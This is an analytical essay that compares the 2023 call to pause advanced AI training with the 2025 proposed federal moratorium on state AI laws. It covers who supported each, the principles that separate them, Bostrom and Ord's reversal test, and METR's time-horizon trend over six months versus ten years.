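In the grid below, the sources after each name support the 2023 position first and then the 2025 one.

| | For the state-law moratorium | Against the state-law moratorium |
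|---|---|---|
| **For the pause** | No clear case | Future of Life Institute: Future of Life Institute's letter, Future of Life Institute's newsletter; Gary Marcus: Future of Life Institute's letter, Hester and Marcus; Marc Rotenberg: Future of Life Institute's letter, Rotenberg and colleagues; Center for Humane Technology, through Harris and Furlong: Future of Life Institute's letter, PolitiFact |
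| **Against the pause** | Andrew Ng: *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation*; Adam Thierer: *Stop the AI Pause*, Frazier and Thierer | No clear case |

Elon Musk comes closest to backing both. He signed the pause letter, and Fortune (2024) reported that he supported SB 1047 in August 2024. He does not seem to have taken a public position on the state-law moratorium, though Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* cites a consultant to groups that opposed it as saying people were trying to get him to weigh in.

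In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act. It relied on the First Amendment but also complained about a "patchwork" of state rules that could deter competition, as Varghese, Baby and Stempel (2026) reported for Reuters. Governor Polis had raised a similar concern when he signed the act. In July, xAI sued Minnesota over its ban on "nudification" technology, according to ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026). Two lawsuits against particular laws are weak evidence that Musk would have wanted Congress to suspend nearly all state AI laws.

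Someone could consistently support both moratoriums. A person who thinks that only Congress should regulate AI, and that labs should wait until it has, would want to stop both the labs and the states.

Judging by what they wrote in 2023, the critics most concerned with present harms probably opposed both moratoriums. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their colleagues rejected the pause letter but wanted disclosure laws of a kind that the House text would have blocked in the states. Ng, who thanked Bender in April 2023 for showing how the letter added to the hype about AI, agreed with her about the pause but had very different ideas about regulation.

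The large AI companies are hard to classify. In 2023 an Anthropic spokesman told Fortune only that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety. Two years later, Dario Amodei opposed the state-law moratorium. Yet TechNet, a trade group that includes Anthropic, had asked for a moratorium on state laws about developing the most advanced models until national standards existed. OpenAI, Google and Meta all asked the White House for some form of preemption. Asking for preemption isn't quite the same as supporting the House text, because Google, for instance, wanted a national framework as well.

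Polls do not settle which side the public was on. The Future of Life Institute claims in its newsletter that Americans of both parties reject preemption "by a 3-to-1 margin", but does not name the pollster or give the question's wording. Three to one could mean 75% against and 25% in favor, or 45% and 15% with the rest undecided. The wording could matter a lot, since a "ban on state AI laws" sounds very different from a "temporary pause" while Congress writes a national law.

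Axios reported in September 2023 that voters had begun telling pollsters repeatedly that they were concerned about AI, but many people who are concerned about a technology don't want to halt it. Hester and Marcus cite a Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 67% doubted that government oversight would be sufficient or timely. They also cite an Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute poll in which 82% of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI. A voter who wants such an agency could easily oppose the House text because it didn't create one, or support preemption because they think a federal agency should be in charge.

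### Principles that treat both moratoria alike

A strict rule that nobody should impose a halt without strong proof that it is needed would rule out both moratoriums. Nora Belrose used a premise like this against the pause. Supporters of the pause could not prove that a model larger than GPT-4 would be dangerous. Supporters of the state-law moratorium had a plausible argument about differing state laws, but nobody had measured how much the differences would cost.

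The opposite rule, that nobody may do something new without strong proof that it is safe, also supports both moratoriums, since it would stop labs from training larger models and states from passing new AI laws. Supporters of each moratorium placed the burden of proof on the activity they distrusted.

An opponent can reject only the pause by adding that the rule protects private companies from governments, not governments from each other. That may be right, but it is a claim about freedom, and the demand for proof adds little to it.

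The principle of allowing time to learn also fails to separate the two moratoria, because it supports both. The pause would have given labs time, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center explains that the state-law moratorium was meant to give Congress time.

People also learn by doing what a moratorium would stop. Belrose thought researchers needed new models to learn how to align AI. Lichfield thought experience with state laws could help anyone trying to write good AI law, especially in Congress. If learning is the goal, deciding which activity people learn more from requires evidence about both AI research and lawmaking.

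One difference does seem to favor the pause, which is that technology is easier to study when it isn't changing. If labs had stopped at GPT-4, a researcher who spent six months testing it would have ended up understanding the most powerful model in existence. Under the state-law moratorium, Congress would have been studying technology that kept changing. According to Obsolete, Sam Altman said in 2025 that AI could outpace a detailed rulemaking process lasting several years. He was warning against rigid rules, but his point also suggests that much of what Congress learned early in a ten-year wait would be out of date by the end.

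Ng would disagree, because he thinks people understand a technology better as it matures. Both effects are real, and which is larger probably depends on the subject. Lawmakers can learn lasting lessons about deepfakes in elections from a couple of campaigns, but a study of what the most advanced model can do goes out of date quickly.

### Principles that can separate them

Someone who thinks private conduct should be free by default has a straightforward reason to reject a government-ordered pause, which would restrict companies, and support the state-law moratorium, which would stop states from restricting them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, called the moratorium the "correct small government position". This argument doesn't depend on the status quo. If states had been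 licensing AI developers for fifty years, a believer in private freedom would still want them to stop.

But the argument gives no reason to oppose the voluntary pause the letter first requested, since labs that agree to stop are using their freedom. It also counts against federal AI rules as much as state ones, so it doesn't suit supporters of the state-law moratorium who wanted Congress to regulate, such as Jay Obernolte. Nearly everyone who believes in private freedom makes an exception for harm to others. If training a very powerful model endangers other people, as the Future of Life Institute thought, it may fall under that exception.

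Not all believers in small government agreed with Sacks. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of very conservative Republicans, opposed the moratorium. Conservatives who want less government overall may like a federal law that removes state rules, but those who want less government from Washington will not.

The Future of Life Institute wrote in 2023 that decisions about AI should not belong to "unelected tech leaders". If elected bodies should decide instead, a government could order a pause, and it would be wrong to bar the states from regulating while Congress had no rules of its own. This principle doesn't depend on the status quo, because it would apply even if companies had been making these decisions for generations. But it gives little support to the voluntary pause, because the labs would still have made the decision.

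Members of Congress are elected too, so a supporter of the state-law moratorium can say that it would have been a decision by the nation's elected representatives, who could have changed it at any time. To reject the moratorium, an opponent needs a reason to prefer state legislatures. Rotenberg and colleagues gave one, arguing that state policymakers are often closest to the communities that AI affects. Another is that some elected body should have rules in force. Obernolte seemed to accept this in February 2025, when he said, "We can't preempt something with nothing", though he supported the House text three months later.

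The law professor Gabe Weil noted that, under the Senate version, the governor alone could have taken the broadband money in many states. The state would then have had to comply for years after that governor left office, even if voters had chosen a successor who wanted to regulate AI.

An essay from the Institute for Law & AI argues that the country should divide authority over AI between the states and the federal government gradually over several years. That approach would allow some preemption, but it is hard to reconcile with suspending nearly all state AI laws at once.

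The principle of avoiding irreversible harm can also favour the 2023 pause and reject the 2025 moratorium. A lab can do a postponed training run six months later, but nobody can undo a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI. Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall, made a similar point about the state-law moratorium. She told PolitiFact that ten years is a whole generation of children, and "You can't undo this experiment." A state that regained its powers in 2035 could protect children from then on, but a child who was eight in 2025 would already be an adult.

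Opponents of a pause can also point to irreversible harms. Belrose feared that a global pause could lead to permanent tyranny, and a patient may die of a disease that a delayed model would have helped to cure. People therefore have to estimate how likely and how large each harm is, not just whether it is irreversible. Ng's estimates differed greatly from the Future of Life Institute's. Someone who shares the institute's estimates can use this principle to support a pause and reject the state-law moratorium, without claiming that either one keeps things as they are.

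### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to detect status quo bias that works in three steps:

1. Someone objects that changing some quantity in one direction would make things worse.
2. Ask whether changing it in the other direction would also make things worse.
3. If the person says yes, ask why the present value happens to be better than the values on both sides of it. Without a good reason, there are grounds to suspect bias.

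"The Reversal Test" uses human intelligence as its example. Many people think it would be bad to raise intelligence with a safe technology, but hardly anyone wants to lower it. Most quantities could take a wide range of values, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present one were the best.

Ng thinks slower AI development would be worse and would welcome faster development, while the Future of Life Institute thinks faster development would be worse and wants it slower. Neither claims that the present speed is ideal, so both pass the test. The result is similar for state AI laws, since Thierer wanted fewer and Marcus wanted states to be free to pass more. By this test, the main campaigners don't show this kind of bias, but the test can't show which of them is right.

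Supporters of a moratorium have a harder case to make if the quantity in question is the level of AI or of law. The institute did not want models more powerful than GPT-4, but it did not want to take GPT-4 away either. It would therefore have to explain why GPT-4 was the right place to stop, when it was just the newest model at the time the institute published the letter. A few months earlier, the same reasoning would have put the ceiling at an older model.

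The institute could reply that it never thought GPT-4 was ideal, and that it would welcome better models once developers could show they were safe. Bostrom and Ord call this the argument from risk. They accept that it can be prudent to leave things alone if the possible losses from a change are very high and the possible gains are low. They also warn that people find it easier to imagine what could go wrong than what could go unexpectedly well.

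Supporters of the state-law moratorium also have to explain why, if fewer rules would help AI, it should not be exempt from fraud law too. Frazier and Thierer, for example, opposed AI-specific rules but relied on general laws like this one. The natural answer is that judges and legislators have improved those laws over a very long time.

Bostrom and Ord consider a similar argument about biology. Evolution has probably given humans roughly the right size of heart, but also a taste for sugar, which helped when food was scarce and now makes people ill. An old adaptation is a poor guide once the environment has changed. Similarly, fraud law still suits a chatbot that makes false claims about vitamin pills, but older law may be much less suited to software that imitates a child's friend.

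Another way to pass the test is to point to transition costs. In Bostrom and Ord's example, few people doubt that metric units are better, but the burden of switching the United States to them might outweigh the benefit. Similarly, someone could think that a different pace of AI development or a different number of state laws would be better, and still oppose the change because of the burden of making it.

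Bostrom and Ord reply that the costs of enhancing intelligence come once, while the benefits are permanent. That reply is much weaker for a moratorium, because a temporary halt incurs costs when it starts and again when it ends. A lab would have to reassign its staff and find other uses for its chips, then start large training runs again. An Illinois employer would drop its procedure for AI job interviews and might have to rebuild it in 2035. These costs count more heavily against the six-month pause, because its benefits would have had less time to make up for them.

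They also designed a double reversal test, which takes transition costs into account. Imagine that an earthquake damages chip factories and slows AI development by a fifth. Governments pay for research into more efficient training, which restores the original speed. Then the factories recover, and development is about to go faster than it did before the earthquake. Should governments cancel the research?

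Someone who supported the research and would now keep it seems to prefer faster AI, and should explain why they opposed faster AI before. But many people would cancel the research. In Bostrom and Ord's version, poison in the water supply lowers everyone's intelligence until a therapy makes up for the loss, and then the poison wears off. The test gives a clear answer for intelligence because almost everyone would refuse to add more poison at that point. People don't agree about the equivalent step for AI.

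The reversal test is also weaker for big changes, as Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote, because the best value is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. The House text would have cut the number of enforceable state AI laws to nearly zero. A person can reasonably dislike both that and states enacting all thousand bills from 2025, since the best number is very likely in between. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they missed a way to meet its burden of proof.

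Finally, the test applies only to arguments about consequences. An attorney general who thinks Congress has no right to take away her state's powers is not claiming that the present number of AI laws is the best one, so the test cannot show that she is biased.

### Six months and ten years of the same trend

People who defend the status quo as a trend want AI development to continue as it has been going. The result depends heavily on how long the trend continues. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

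At that rate, the time horizon would double about 1.7 times in six months (6 ÷ 3.6), growing by a factor of about 3.2 (2<sup>1.67</sup>). The best public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026, so they would reach about 86 hours by May 2027. If a six-month pause had started in November and stopped all of this progress, the limit would have stayed at 27 hours.

Ten years contains 33 doublings, which would multiply the time horizon by about ten billion, from 27 hours of work to more than 30 million years. This number is not a credible forecast.

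Small errors also matter far more over ten years than over six months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. An error of 10% either way would change the six-month figure only to between 2.9 and 3.6. Over ten years, the same 10% error would make the highest estimate about a hundred times the lowest.

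Even the six-month figure needs careful interpretation. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to show that equal proportional increases in time horizon are not equally difficult to achieve. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a model with 3.2 times the time horizon is not 3.2 times as capable in any general sense.

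AI may also improve more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The projected length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times what OpenAI reported and 41 times what Google reported. Naam found that this gap was widening, which suggests that the length of real work tasks AI can complete takes longer than 3.6 months to double.

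Over six months, the trend is a usable baseline, so both opponents and supporters of a pause can say roughly what it would hold back. Ten years is too long for that. Supporters of the state-law moratorium could promise that developers would stay free of most state AI rules until 2035, but they could not say what AI would be like by then, so they could not honestly describe the result as the status quo.

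Their opponents would have the same trouble if they used the trend in state lawmaking as their status quo. State AI bills nearly doubled in 2025, and ten more years of doubling would mean more than a million bills a year, but growth already seems to have slowed in 2026.
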